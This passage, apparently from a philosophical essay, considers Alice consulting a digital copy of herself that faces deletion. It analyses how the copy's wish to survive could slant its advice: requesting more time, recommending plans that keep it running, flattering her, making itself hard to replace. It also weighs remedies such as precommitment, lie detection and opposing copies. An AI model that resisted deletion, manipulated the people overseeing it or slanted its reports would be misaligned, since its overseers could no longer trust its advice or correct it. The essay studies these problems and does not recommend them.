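The copy could most easily benefit itself by asking for more time. At the speed that fits a year into a weekend, one extra hour for Alice gives the copy about six days, and waiting until Tuesday gives it nearly five months. The request would be hard to refuse, because the question is difficult and a conscientious adviser might ask for the same thing. Alice can't tell from the request alone whether the copy needs more time to think or is only trying to live longer.

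The copy could also recommend a plan that needs copies. It might tell Alice to go home to her family and leave it running to work on the disease. This would solve her problem, since somebody with her training and devotion would do the research while she spent her evenings at home. It might be the best plan, but a copy that cared only about surviving would also recommend it.

Suppose that on Friday Alice gives this plan a 30% chance of being best. She thinks the copy is equally likely to be disinterested or self-interested. A disinterested copy, let us say, always finds the best plan and reports it, while a self-interested one recommends keeping itself running whatever it finds. If the copy recommends this plan, the chance that it is best is

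0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = about 46%

whereas it would be 100% if she knew that the copy was disinterested. A year of thought has raised her confidence by only 16 percentage points. If the copy recommends a plan that includes its own deletion, however, she can be sure on these assumptions that it is disinterested and right. Her confidence in the advice depends on whether the copy had anything to gain by giving it.

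A more calculating copy might give whatever answer seemed most likely to earn a reprieve. It knows what Alice hopes to hear and remembers which arguments have moved her before. It could praise the choice she was already leaning towards and mention, near the end, how much it would have liked to see her mother again. Or it could make itself hard to replace by describing a promising line of research in notes that only it could explain.

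Even an honest copy could wrongly conclude that the world needs it. People often examine an unwelcome argument more carefully than a welcome one, and the copy has a year to examine the argument for its deletion. Alice would have trouble noticing the mistake, because she shares the copy's habits of thought and would probably find the same reasoning persuasive.

### Removing the stake

Alice could decide the copy's fate before it says anything. If it will be deleted at nine on Monday whatever its report contains, it can't delay the deletion by asking for more time or prevent it by flattering her. But the copy has to believe this, and it knows Alice well enough to suspect that a moving letter would change her mind. She would have to give up the power to decide, perhaps by giving someone else sole control of the computer. She then couldn't save the copy even if its report convinced her that deletion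 was wrong.

A copy with no hope of a reprieve also has less reason to do the work. It might neglect the work for most of its year and rush the report at the end. Alice would be relying on it caring about her or the disease, or on its pride in doing a job properly. If she had promised on Friday to do the work whichever mind she turned out to be, that might help, but the copy could still break the promise.

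She could instead guarantee that the copy will keep running. This removes the fear of deletion, but the copy will still have interests that compete with hers. If its upkeep comes out of her salary, it has a reason to prefer that she keep the better-paid job. She can avoid this by paying for its upkeep in advance, but it may still want more computing power or a place in her family's life.

The guarantee also changes the question. If the copy is going to spend decades on the disease, Alice's own work may add less to the search for a cure, which is a good reason for her to choose her family. The copy might honestly tell her so. But she wanted to know which life she valued more when only she could live it, and having a second researcher may make that harder to find out.

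Another remedy is to ask only impersonal questions, such as which of three treatments is most likely to work. Both minds want a cure, so the copy has some reason to answer well. But a copy that values its own life may accept a slightly worse chance of a cure in exchange for survival, so it could favour whichever treatment needs the most computing. The larger problem is that Alice did not make the copy for impersonal questions, which other researchers can answer without remembering her life.

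Alice might try to check the copy's honesty. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that one copy could supervise others as they explore a risky line of thought in a locked room. The supervisor would read their conclusions only if they all passed a lie-detector test when they said they had not come across a dangerous idea. Alice could use a similar test to ask whether the copy had slanted its report. If the test worked, it would catch a deliberate lie, but not a copy that had persuaded itself its slanted report was true.

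A parliament of copies has a similar weakness. Voting might cancel out their individual mistakes, but it would not correct the bias they share from wanting to live. Alice could give two copies opposite stakes, so that one keeps running if she chooses research and the other if she chooses her family. She would then hear the best case for each side, as a court does from opposing lawyers. But neither copy would have much reason to tell her which side it believed, and whichever copy failed to persuade her would be deleted.

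The most thorough remedy is to avoid consulting a person at all. In a comment under Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a machine that observes how a person makes decisions and builds an abstract model of the process. The machine then replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own better information. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the adjusted model would choose water. A model like this would not ask for more time or a reprieve, as long as it did not contain a person.

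But if the model accurately predicted the report that Alice's copy would write, the prediction would include the flattery and the requests for more time. To avoid these, the model would have to predict what Alice would conclude if she had a year to think and nothing to gain or lose by her answer. She has never been in that position, so nobody could check the prediction against anything she has done.
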